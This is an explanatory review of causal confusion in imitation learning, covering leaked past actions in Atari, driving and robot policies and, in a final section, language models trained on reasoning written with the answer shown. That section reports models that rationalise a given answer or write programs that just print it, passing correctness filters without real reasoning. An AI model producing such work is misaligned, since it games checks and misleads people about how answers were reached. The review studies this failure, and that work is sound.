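In the other version, the student acts under random masks, and the algorithm asks the expert to label the states where the masked policies disagree most. It then scores each mask by how well its policy matches those labels. A state where the brake light is on and the road is clear would be a good choice, because a policy that has the light as an input would act differently from one that doesn't.

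### What mask selection recovered and what it cost

The method found the correct mask within tens of episodes in both MountainCar and Hopper when it used returns. GAIL, an imitation method that rewards a student for behaviour a second network can't distinguish from the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The leak made little difference to GAIL, but GAIL never did better than chance on the Atari games.

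For those games, de Haan and colleagues allowed 1,000 episodes of selection. All the students in this table see the compressed screen.

| Student | Pong | Enduro | UpNDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 12.3 | 36.7 | 54.5 |
| Leak | −4.0 | 28.2 | 24.0 |
| Leak, mask selected by returns | 11.6 | 32.4 | 66.3 |
| Leak, random masks in training only | −8.3 | 28.2 | 40.4 |

Selection recovered nearly all of the loss in Pong and about half of it in Enduro. In UpNDown, the student with selection did better than the one without a leak. Training with random masks but then showing the student everything, which amounts to dropout, helped only in UpNDown. Compression itself lowered the score of the student without a leak in UpNDown, from 80.9 on the full screen to 54.5 on the compressed one.

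The researchers also checked what the selected mask hid in Pong. They replaced the hidden numbers with random values and reconstructed the frame. The ball and paddles stayed where they were, while the digit changed or became unreadable. When they hid the same quantity of randomly chosen numbers, the ball and paddles changed too.

Expert queries were less effective, closing only part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper and failing in the Atari games. But the experiments used few of them, fewer than 20 in MountainCar and about 140 in Hopper. DAgger needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward, because two different policies can both play well.

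Selection by returns therefore worked better, but it requires a reward signal, which people often use imitation learning to avoid, and running policies that may be bad. Playing a thousand games of Pong takes only computing time, but tests on a road would include some policies that brake only when the brake light is already on.

The method also depends on the observation's variables being separate. To test this, de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three numbers so that each became a mixture of position, velocity and previous action. No mask can then remove the leak without also removing useful information. With the rotation, the return was −145 after 30 episodes, compared with −137 without it, and −165 after 20 expert queries, compared with −140.

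Later researchers have tried to relax these requirements. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) choose a mask by varying the system's starting state. They need no expert queries or rewards, but they still assume separate variables. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply masks directly to the features of a standard image network. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a cube from one hand to the other with six other cubes on the table. When those six cubes were removed, ordinary imitation failed badly, while the masked version did much better.

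Chen and colleagues also argue that separate variables are unnecessary, and prove that the expert's action remains a well-defined function of its causes even when the inputs influence one another. The rotation tests whether masking works when every available number mixes a cause with a nuisance. The function can still be well defined in that case, but masking any number removes part of a cause along with the nuisance. Chen and colleagues' robot results suggest that features from a standard network are often separate enough for masking to work in practice.

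### Hiding whole objects

A student that must never act during training cannot use selection by returns. For this case, *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, which makes it harder for the student to depend on any single object.

OREO first trains a network that compresses each image into a grid and labels every cell with one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During imitation, OREO hides each code with probability one half, which removes every cell with that code. The student must predict the expert's action from the remaining cells. After training, no codes are hidden. Ordinary dropout hides cells independently, which usually leaves enough of a digit visible to read it.

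Park and colleagues added the previous action to the observation in 27 Atari games and scored students on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. They also ran the unaltered games. The table gives the mean score over all 27 games.

| Method | With the planted action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 73.2% | 82.0% |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 91.5% |
| DropBlock (hides square patches) | 91.7% | 99.0% |
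| OREO | 105.6% | 114.9% |

OREO had the best mean in both conditions, but took about six hours to train instead of three. It evidently produces better students, but the averages do not show that it makes them less sensitive to the added digit. The planted action lowered the mean by 8.8 points for behavioural cloning and by 9.3 points for OREO, and OREO's advantage over cloning was about 32 points with the planted action and 33 without it. The medians, which a few high-scoring games cannot distort, are lower but follow the same pattern.

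Park and colleagues attribute the gain on the unaltered games to existing leaks, and they found one in Pong. They trained some students on the normal screen, which displays the score, and others on a screen with the score hidden. Students trained with the score visible averaged 3.1 on the normal screen and fell to −15.6 when the score was hidden. Students trained with the score hidden averaged 15.9 on the normal screen and 16.6 when the score was hidden. The paper does not establish how the score helps to predict the expert's action. Perhaps it shows how far a recorded match has progressed, which helps a student memorise what comes next.

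OREO also helped in the driving simulator CARLA, where the observations contained no planted leak. The success rate rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles. Some of these gains may come from ordinary protection against overfitting, since hiding parts of the input often helps students trained on little data.

Mask selection did poorly in the same study. The public code covered only MountainCar, so Park and colleagues rebuilt the method for the Atari games. Their students predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the compression network was also trained to predict actions. Even with that change, the mean without selection was 71.7%, slightly below plain cloning. Selecting masks over 100 episodes helped only a little in the six games they tried. De Haan and colleagues had used 1,000 episodes, so this was not a full replication,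 but it suggests that the method's weak step is separating a complex image into variables.

### How far a planted leak generalises

Deliberately adding the expert's action to one student's observations gives good evidence of whether the leak causes a change in reward. Both students have the same demonstrations, network and training, so a consistent difference in reward must come from the added input.

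Experiments with a planted digit are poor evidence of how often leaks occur or how much they usually harm performance. The digit is legible, always present and always correct, while traces in natural recordings are often faint or intermittent. The digit's effect also varies between studies. It lowered the Pong score by 19 points in de Haan and colleagues' 2019 study, but by only half a point, from 3.7 to 3.2, for behavioural cloning in Park and colleagues' version. Across Park and colleagues' 27 games, cloning did worse with the digit in 18, better in eight and the same in one. The two studies used different experts. Park and colleagues also showed the student one frame instead of two and had about 41,000 recorded steps of Pong, while de Haan and colleagues used up to 800,000. The score display may also have already harmed the student's performance, so that adding the digit made little further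 difference.

To measure a natural leak, researchers have to remove a suspected input from natural recordings, as Park and colleagues did with the score, but someone has to suspect that input first. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use the expert's gaze to identify which inputs to suspect. They tracked where people looked during 1,160 minutes of Atari play and trained the student's image network to respond most strongly in the same places. Players had no reason to look at the planted digit, so the student learned to give it less weight. GABRIL's improvement over behavioural cloning was about 179% larger than the next best method's, and adding gaze to OREO improved OREO too. The student needs gaze data only during training. However, the approach assumes that the expert doesn't look at the misleading object, which isn't true of a driver who glances at the dashboard.

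### A correction module that sees the action it corrects

In all these experiments, the extra input is correlated with the expert's action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the extra input is part of the training label.

Their robots run on a large pretrained action model, the base model, whose weights stay fixed. A small network called the residual head adds a correction to each of its actions. When the robot is about to fail, a human operator takes over, and the head learns from the difference between the two actions:

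correction = operator's action − base model's action.

If the small head sees the action it is supposed to correct, it can end up controlling the robot by itself. Suppose the base model would move the gripper 5 mm to the right and the operator moves it 2 mm, so the label is −3. If the base model had proposed 9 mm in the same scene, the label would have been −7. The head can get both labels right by working out the operator's 2 mm from the camera images and subtracting the proposal. When the head's output is added to the base model's action, that action cancels, leaving only the head's estimate of the operator's movement.

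Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction in this way is equivalent to behavioural cloning. Write b for the base model's action, h for the operator's, x for the images and robot state, and Δ for the head. The head's error on an example is

Δ(b, x) − (h − b) = [b + Δ(b, x)] − h.

The right-hand side is the error of a policy f = b + Δ that imitates the operator directly, so every head corresponds to a policy with the same errors. Every policy f also corresponds to a head, because the head receives b as an input and can subtract it from f. The best heads therefore correspond exactly to the best cloned policies, for any training set of any size.

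Guo and colleagues conclude that confusion is inevitable once the head receives the base action as input, which is more than the theorem establishes. The candidates also include a policy that follows the base model and adjusts it slightly, and the theorem does not rule out that training finds it. The proof also assumes that the head can represent any function of its inputs. A head that powerful could calculate the base model's action from the images and state, at least if the base model is deterministic and the instruction is fixed, and could then cancel the action without receiving it as input. The argument for hiding the action is therefore practical, since a small network can easily subtract a number it is given but cannot easily reproduce a large model's output.

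As with a leak, the learner can copy part of the label from the input, which leaves a harder problem than the one the designer had in mind. But this is also not quite a leak in the sense used so far, because the base model's action is still available at deployment and keeps its meaning.

The remedy is to replace the base model's action in the head's input with just the length of the proposed movement. The head also receives the images, the robot's state and the time. The length indicates how large a correction might be, but not its direction.

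In a real-world test, a robot arm had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip. The base model, π0.5, had trained on five hours of demonstrations and succeeded in 10.0% of attempts. Using two hours of operator takeovers, the new method raised this to 53.3%. Retraining the base model on demonstrations that included the same two hours raised it to only 20.0%. Each figure comes from 30 attempts. The 53.3% is for the whole system, which also adjusts the labels for the operator's slower pace and learns which camera to rely on.

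In an ablation, the researchers changed one component at a time to isolate the effect of hiding the base model's action from the head. The task was to place a soft thermal pad on a target in simulation. The base model alone succeeded in 57.5% of episodes and the full method in 95.0%. When the head also received the base model's action as input, success fell to 40.0%. The other changes lowered success less, to 77.5% when the labels kept the operator's pace and to 90.0% without the camera weighting.

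The percentages imply about 40 episodes per setting. That is enough to show that the extra input hurt the full method, but the shortfall against the base model alone could be due to chance. In many failed episodes, the gripper reached the target, then moved slightly back and forth above it until time ran out.

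## Copied actions in driving and robot policies

In most driving and robot data, the expert's last action leaks indirectly, through inputs such as the car's recent positions, its speed or the last few camera frames. Engineers include these inputs because the student needs some of the information in them, and removing the inputs would remove that information too.

*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) describes driving policies trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The expert was the game's own navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. Each policy received the front camera image and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, and chose among nine combinations of steering and speed. In some versions, the overhead picture also showed where the car itself had just been.

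| Overhead picture | Past positions shown | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 236 | 2.5 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 97 | 6.6 |

The held-out measure, which Wang and colleagues call perplexity, is the average negative log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. In natural logarithms, the drop from 0.989 to 0.834 corresponds to a rise in this probability from about 37% to 43%. The policy that predicted better drove 46% less far before the game intervened and collided almost twice as often.

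Wang and colleagues attribute this to behavioural cloning overfitting the expert's data. But the fit improved on held-out data, so this isn't overfitting in the usual sense. De Haan and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that causal confusion occurs without a planted leak. That reading is more convincing, but it may not explain all of the harm. In the same study, adding a road map to the overhead picture also shortened the distance, to 219 and 214, without improving the held-out loss, so some of the harm may come from any extra input. Still, past positions did far more damage than the map and were the only addition that improved the fit.

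ChauffeurNet, a driving model that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described in 2018, had already shown similar symptoms, and its designers responded by randomly hiding the inputs that might reveal past actions, a technique called dropout. Dropout has not transferred well to stacks of observations. When Wen and colleagues applied it to the earlier observations in six simulated robot tasks, the students did worse than plain cloning in five. They point out that ChauffeurNet's designers could isolate the misleading input, while in the robot tasks a student has to work out the robot's previous action from many numbers at once, and those numbers also show its speed.

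### A stopped car stays stopped

A policy can copy past actions without seeing any history. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, gave a driving policy a single camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left" and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car is usually waiting at a light or behind another car, and is almost always still waiting at the next step. The policy learns not to accelerate when the car is stopped. It stops too often and has trouble starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem.

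"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" measured the inertia problem, in which a policy stops the car and doesn't start it again. It counted the failed trips in CARLA in which the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit. It compared policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures grew with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours did best. All of the driving came from one small town, so the extra hours mostly repeated the same steady driving and waiting.

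The policy needs the car's speed to judge whether to speed up or slow down, so leaving it out would not solve this. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also predict the speed from the image alone. The image layers then have to pick up visible signs of how fast a car should be going, such as a green light or a clear road. In an unfamiliar town and unfamiliar weather, the added task raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic it made almost no difference (54% and 56%), and some cars still failed to restart.

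Any single comparison of this kind may be unreliable, because two policies in the study with the same design and data, but different random seeds, failed in different ways. One hit other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop when nothing was in its way.

### The car's own speed on a real-world benchmark

Developers trained and scored many later systems on recordings of human driving. On the nuScenes dataset, a system predicts the car's path over the next three seconds and scores worse the further its prediction is from the path the human took. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested a small network that received no camera images, only the car's velocity, acceleration, heading and driving command.

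| System | Cameras | Car's own motion given to the planner | Average error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 |
| Small network | No | Yes | 0.35 |
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 |

(In the two "No" rows, the systems receive no information about the car's own motion anywhere.)

The blind network matched the best systems, and even a rule that kept going straight at the current speed beat both camera systems when they weren't given the car's motion. This is possible because 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead. Li and colleagues then blanked every camera image given to VAD. Its object detection collapsed, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set the speed input to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd.

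These results show that the benchmark scores could not distinguish a system that responds to the road from one that extrapolates its own motion. They don't show that using speed made any system drive worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, giving VAD's planner the car's motion slightly reduced how often a planned path crossed the edge of the road, from 2.72% to 2.47%. But a human was driving in all these recordings, and the harm that Codevilla and colleagues found appears only when the speed results from the policy's own earlier choices.

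Newer systems still have this problem. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes end-to-end models that "drive by inertia" and attributes this to designs that give the planner unfiltered access to the car's motion. Its proposed design, AdaptiveAD, uses one branch to plan from the surroundings alone and combines that plan with reasoning based on the car's state.

### Steering at the next point on the route

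CARLA systems can learn another shortcut from their route, which they receive as a series of widely spaced coordinates called target points. The expert's path nearly always leads towards the next one. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that nearly all of the leading systems had learned to steer towards the next target point. This shortcut even raised their scores, because it brought cars that had drifted off course back to the route.

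*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that the car swerves towards the point even when it lies in the next lane, regardless of traffic, or inside an obstacle. If the point is far away or behind the car, as can happen on a roundabout, the model fails to plan a coherent path. These failures occurred in clear weather on open roads, so poor visibility was not the cause.

Earlier work had attributed the habit to a weak representation of the scene, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it persisted with a stronger one. They identify two other causes. The first is that a single point gives too little information about a manoeuvre such as a lane change. The second is that their starting network added the point's coordinates in a small module at the end, where it could hardly combine them with the camera input. They removed that module and fed the point in alongside the scene, then added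 the previous and following points. The table gives the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions.

| Change, added cumulatively | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original system and expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the student can see | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point fed in with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

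With a larger dataset, the system scored 95 on Bench2Drive. The fix also made cars miss the route more often, because they no longer snapped back to it after straying.

A target point is not a leak in the same way as a brake light, because the navigation system supplies it in both training and use, and the student's actions do not produce it. The problem is that heading for the point correlates with safe driving only while the car is on the route and the next lane is clear.

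The largest gain on the longer routes came from changing the expert that the student imitates. CARLA's usual expert is a program that reads the simulator's internal state, so it brakes for pedestrians the student's cameras cannot see and drives through gaps it can judge only by knowing other cars' exact speeds. This is the imitation gap that Weihs and colleagues analysed. Nguyen and colleagues restricted the expert to objects within the student's view and made it slow down in darkness and heavy rain. The expert's own score stayed the same, but its students scored 11.5 points higher on Longest6 v2.

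### Predicting a policy's next action from its past ones

Driving scores show that a policy fails, but not whether it fails by repeating its previous actions. Wen and colleagues test for this by recording the student's actions as it acts, then training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, without any observations. They do the same with the expert's actions. If the student is copying, its next action should be easier to predict than the expert's.

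The method was tested on six simulated robots that met both of the paper's conditions for copying: correlated actions and a history that reveals them. The student saw joint positions in two successive frames but no velocities, so it needed the earlier frame to know how the robot was moving, but that frame also revealed the previous action.

In this table, the ratio is the expert's prediction error divided by the student's. A ratio above 1 means the student is more predictable than the expert. The remedy is the adversarial method described below.

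| Task | Ratio, cloning | Ratio, remedy | Reward, cloning | Reward, remedy | Reward, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.5 | 3.1 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 1.8 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 8.0 | 3.8 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 38.5 | 5.2 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | 0.5 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 0.8 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

All six students were more predictable than their experts. The effect was visible in Walker2d, where the robot kept its right knee straight when it should have bent it, and fell over.

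Wen and colleagues report that the more predictable students earned a smaller share of the expert's reward. This relation is weak across tasks. Ant's student had the second-highest ratio but earned 75% of the expert's reward, while Walker2d's student had half that ratio and earned 24%. The comparison within each task is better evidence, because the remedy lowered the ratio and raised the reward in all six tasks. In Humanoid, though, the ratio fell from 38.5 to 5.2 and the reward barely rose, so copying explained only a small part of that student's poor performance.

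A student's actions can also be predictable without copying. Experts act with some random variation, and a student that learns the average action will act more smoothly than any expert, with or without a history. To check this, the researchers trained another student on single frames that included the velocities. In Humanoid, its actions were almost as hard to predict as the expert's, so smoothing cannot explain the ratio of 38.5. In Reacher and HalfCheetah, its actions were nearly as predictable as those of the student with the history, so a ratio of 3 or 4 in those tasks is weak evidence of copying.

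The history also helped, since students with two frames outscored students with one in five of the six tasks and roughly matched them in Humanoid. Copying reduced the benefit of the history but, unlike in Grand Theft Auto, rarely made the history harmful.

### Taking the last action out of the features

One remedy is to remove information about the previous action from the student's internal features. Wen and colleagues first consider doing this with an adversary, a second network trained to recover the previous action from those features while the student is trained to make it fail. This also removes much of the information about the correct current action, because the two actions are usually the same.

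The solution, a target-conditioned adversary, also receives the correct current action as input. In the traffic-light recording, the adversary can predict that the previous action was the same as the current one and be right on 98 of 99 steps without using the features. Removing information from the features on those steps therefore doesn't help the student. On step 61, however, the driver accelerates after braking, and the adversary can predict the brake only if the features still contain it. Training therefore pushes the student to remove the previous action from its features on the one step where copying that action would be wrong.

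In full, the student minimises

error in its own action − α · (adversary's error) + λ · KL,

where α and λ are fixed weights. The KL term compares the distribution of the features with a standard bell curve, which charges the student for every bit of information it keeps.

In Hopper, a network could predict the previous action from the current action and an ordinary student's features with an error of 0.38 (in thousandths). When the student was trained with the adversary but without the KL term, the error was 5.97, no better than the 5.00 the network achieved from the current action alone. This second student had a higher error on held-out expert data than the ordinary one (9.48 versus 0.89), but it also earned a higher reward (683 versus 293). Choosing between the two by held-out error would therefore have selected the student with the lower reward.

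The method did not carry over to camera images. Wen and colleagues report that its gains there were not significant. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that it did slightly worse than plain cloning in CARLA and much worse when HalfCheetah learned from images, with a reward of 270 against 615 for plain cloning.

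Chuang and colleagues instead split the network in two. One part, the memory module, receives the recent frames and learns to predict the change in the expert's action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, rather than the action itself. The other part receives only the current frame and the memory module's features, and outputs the action. Training this second part does not change the memory module, so it cannot lead the module to pass on the old action.

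The argument for predicting the change is short. Write m for the memory features and r for the change. The features should be informative about the current action even to someone who already knows the previous one. That quantity is

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m),

where H is entropy, or remaining uncertainty. The equality holds because, once the previous action is known, knowing the current action and knowing the change amount to the same thing. The inequality holds because dropping a known fact can only increase uncertainty. Training does not affect H(r | aₜ₋₁), so making the change predictable from m raises the lower bound. As the researchers acknowledge, this does not guarantee that m contains nothing about the previous action.

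The tests used CARLA's dense traffic with the speed input removed, so the policy had to judge motion from the frames. A policy given one frame completed 13.1 out of 100 trips, and one given seven frames completed 34.1. Residual prediction raised this to 52.0, compared with 42.7 for DAgger with 150,000 expert labels and 35.6 for dropout on the earlier frames.

Chuang and colleagues also tested directly for copying. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep going, then replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, as if the car had been standing still. The current view of the road was unchanged, so a policy that relied on it would still have kept going. The plain policy's output changed to stopping in 40.9% of cases, compared with 16.2% for the policy with residual prediction.

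One of their control experiments casts doubt on the explanation. When the memory module learned to predict the previous action, the information it was supposed to lose, the policy still completed 47.0 trips. That is better than plain cloning, and the difference from 52.0 is within the noise. Much of the improvement may therefore come from separating the two parts of the network, whatever the memory module predicts.

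### Robot policies that depend too little on the past

More recent robot policies seem to have the opposite fault. A regression policy outputs one action for each input. A diffusion policy refines random numbers step by step into a short sequence of actions, so it can represent several ways of doing a task and choose one at random. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied the predictability test to both on three simulated manipulation tasks. The regression policies were more predictable than the human demonstrators, as Wen and colleagues would expect. The diffusion policies were far less predictable, with ratios of roughly a tenth to a hundredth, even though they received a long history.

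Torne and colleagues infer that diffusion policies underuse their past actions. This is plausible, since a policy that chooses again every few steps which way to go around an obstacle will act inconsistently. But the test measures the actions, not what the policy based them on, and a policy that makes mistakes for any other reason will also be hard to predict.

Their remedy, past-token prediction, makes the policy output its past actions as well as its future ones, which forces it to retain the information that the adversary was designed to remove. They compared policies given a history of 16 time steps with policies given only the current frame and the one before. The table shows average success rates over four existing tasks and over two new tasks that need memory. In one of the new tasks, a robot arm must move a block to the centre and then return it to its starting position.

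| Policy | Four existing tasks | Two memory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, short history | 64.3% | 20.0% |
| Diffusion, long history | 19.0% | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, long history, predicts past actions | 73.3% | 95.5% |
| Regression, short history | 36.3% | 21.5% |
| Regression, long history | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| Regression, long history, predicts past actions | 54.5% | 94.5% |

Diffusion policies that predicted past actions succeeded 70% of the time on average on four tasks with real robots, such as adding exactly two scoops to a bowl, compared with 15% for policies with a short history.

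The policies in the regression rows repeated their actions more than the demonstrators did. Yet a long history raised them from 21.5% to 94.5% on the memory tasks without any remedy, so a ratio above 1 evidently does not mean that a policy will fail.

To save memory, Torne and colleagues also trained the image encoders of the long-history policies in their main comparison on short histories and then froze them. An image encoder is the part of the network that turns a picture into features. The researchers say this approach speeds up training without affecting performance.

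*Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined that claim in a study of nearly 200 policies. Predicting past actions, which the original diffusion policy already did, had limited and inconsistent benefits on its own. Freezing the encoder contributed to the gains, alone or combined with past-action prediction, except on a task in which the robot pushes a block to the centre and back to the side it came from. Freezing may help because it leaves the policy with less to fit to a small set of demonstrations, though the study does not test this.

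Agarwal and colleagues also question the 19.0% figure that makes the remedy look so effective. Torne and colleagues used a transformer design that did badly in the new study, even when enlarged. With a different network, lengthening the history worked on many tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained each policy only once and reported its best saved version, so small differences between their policies mean little. But the transformer did much worse, and they tested each simulated policy in 200 trials.

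### When copying still occurs

The results of the two studies that varied the amount of data seem to conflict. In Codevilla and colleagues' driving experiments, cars failed to restart more often when there was more training data. In Agarwal and colleagues' robot experiments, more demonstrations reduced the disadvantage of a long history, and turned it into an advantage on one task that needed memory. The results probably differ because of what the extra data contained. Every additional robot demonstration covers the whole task, including each moment when the robot has to switch from one movement to another, whereas an additional hour of driving round the same town is mostly cruising and waiting. A student needs more examples like step 61 of the traffic-light recording, where the right action differs from the last one.

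It also matters how easily a student can recover past actions from its input. The researchers who named the copycat problem did not find it in Atari Pong when students learned from ordinary screen frames. But in de Haan and colleagues' experiment, printing the previous action on the Pong screen cut the score sharply. Ordinary Pong frames may not show the previous action clearly enough for students to learn to copy it. Nobody has a general account of when the previous action will be easier for a network to extract than the next one.

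On this evidence, copying is still most likely when a policy outputs a single best action or path, receives its own speed or recent motion as input, and learns from long stretches of steady behaviour. Many driving systems fit this description better than current robot arms do. Developers who test such a system only on recordings will not detect the copying.

It is still unclear whether diffusion policies copy past actions. With 50 demonstrations of a task of fitting a square part over a peg, Agarwal and colleagues found that longer histories lowered both the loss on held-out demonstrations and the success rate, just as past positions did in Grand Theft Auto. They suspect overfitting to a small dataset, followed by covariate shift once the robot acts for itself. Failures on the pushing task usually came from poor pushing, not from losing the information about where the block belonged. Neither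 observation rules out copying, and they note that no one has yet rigorously studied how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies.

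## Training examples written by a model that was shown the answer

Developers of language models often leak the answer on purpose by showing it to the model that writes the training examples, whereas in driving and robot data the expert's last action usually reaches the student by accident.

### Why developers show the answer

An influential version of the method is *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, a handful of worked examples and had it attempt every problem in a training set. They trained the original model on the chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, then repeated the process with the improved model.

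This loop eventually stalls because problems the model never solves add no training examples. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model a second attempt at each failed problem with the correct answer marked in the prompt, a step they call rationalisation. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, so the model only has to explain why. If the new chain of reasoning ended in the marked answer, the researchers added it to the training data without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

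On CommonsenseQA, which has five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, rationalisation raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On the grade-school word problems of GSM8K, it made almost no difference (10.1% without it, 10.7% with it), but it supplied reasoning chains for only 0.5% of those problems. Zelikman and colleagues left open when and why rationalisation helps.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left rationalisation out of a similar method because in preliminary tests it produced many more chains with faulty reasoning and a correct answer. Toshniwal, Moshkov and colleagues (2024), in *OpenMathInstruct-1*, gave a model the reference solution to each problem and had it write a new solution that could use Python code. Many of the new solutions just copied the answer, for example with a program that only prints it, and the copying took so many forms that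 the researchers struggled to filter it out.

*See, Think, Learn* (2025), a method for models that reason about images, still puts the correct answer in the prompt when the model explains why the other options are wrong, then leaves it out of the prompt during training.

### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee and colleagues isolated the effect of showing the model the answer by using the same problems with and without it. Comparing training with and without rationalisation cannot isolate this effect, because the problems that the model solves only after seeing the answer are also the hardest ones. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote two chains of reasoning for each mathematics problem from the problem alone, and two more from a prompt that added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers discarded every chain with a wrong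 final answer and kept the 935 problems that still had a chain of each kind.

They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind chains and another on the answer-conditioned chains, with identical settings. Neither student saw the answer in its prompt. For the programming tests, they repeated the procedure with 379 programming problems, where the writer saw a reference program and they kept only chains that passed the problem's tests. The table gives average scores over three training runs, and the losses were calculated from unrounded scores.

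| Benchmark | Answer-blind | Answer-conditioned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 95.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Minerva (university-level science) | 48.7 | 38.5 | 10.2 |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 71.7 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 68.3 | 58.8 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 72.8 | 63.6 | 9.2 |
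| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6 | 40.2 | −2.6 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8 | 54.0 | 0.8 |

Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500. The answer-blind student therefore stayed at that level, while the other student lost an ability the model already had. That loss took only about 20 weight updates, since training used 935 examples in batches of 48.

On MATH-500, the loss rose from zero on the easiest of five difficulty levels to about 20 points on the two hardest. The AIME set has only 60 problems, but the loss there was 26 to 29 points in all three runs. The programming results are less certain. The MBPP+ loss ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points, and the HumanEval+ loss was only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so it could be due to chance.

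Lee and colleagues say the multiple-choice tests showed no loss because they require choosing an answer instead of deriving one. This explanation is less convincing for GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level questions often take several steps. Qwen3-8B also scored only 41.9 on GPQA-Diamond in their study before further training. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 58.1 before further training and 49.5 after training on chains written with the answer in view. That drop may have other causes, because the study did not test an answer-blind student on GPQA-Diamond for comparison. Still, the lack of a loss in Lee and colleagues' study may partly reflect a test setup in which the model reasoned less.

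Length could also explain the losses, since the answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind chain to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct final answer, and trained another student on the result. That student scored 95.0 on MATH-500. The cut probably removed mostly checking, because the answer first appears after 12,200 characters in the median answer-blind chain, and the median answer-conditioned chain is 18,200 characters long. A similar control on MBPP+ scored 70.7, compared with 70.8 for full answer-blind chains and 59.2 for answer-conditioned ones.

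After training on answer-blind chains from two unrelated teachers, GLM-Z1-9B and a Llama-based Nemotron model, Qwen3-8B scored 93.0 and 94.0 on MATH-500, a point or two below its untrained score. After training on answer-conditioned chains from the same teachers, it scored 82.8 and 79.2. These results count against the explanation that any text Qwen3-8B would not have written itself does similar damage.

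### Where the answer first appears

Suppose the problem is to find how much Lynne spent on nine books at $7 each and three magazines at $4 each. A model that hasn't seen the answer works out $63 and $12 and adds them, while a model that was shown the answer might start its reasoning by stating that the total should be $75 and then do the same sums.

Lee and colleagues measure this difference with the answer-first rate, the share of chains that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 26.6% for the answer-blind chains and 47.4% for the answer-conditioned ones. (The rise in this rate also tracked the size of the loss across eight models.)

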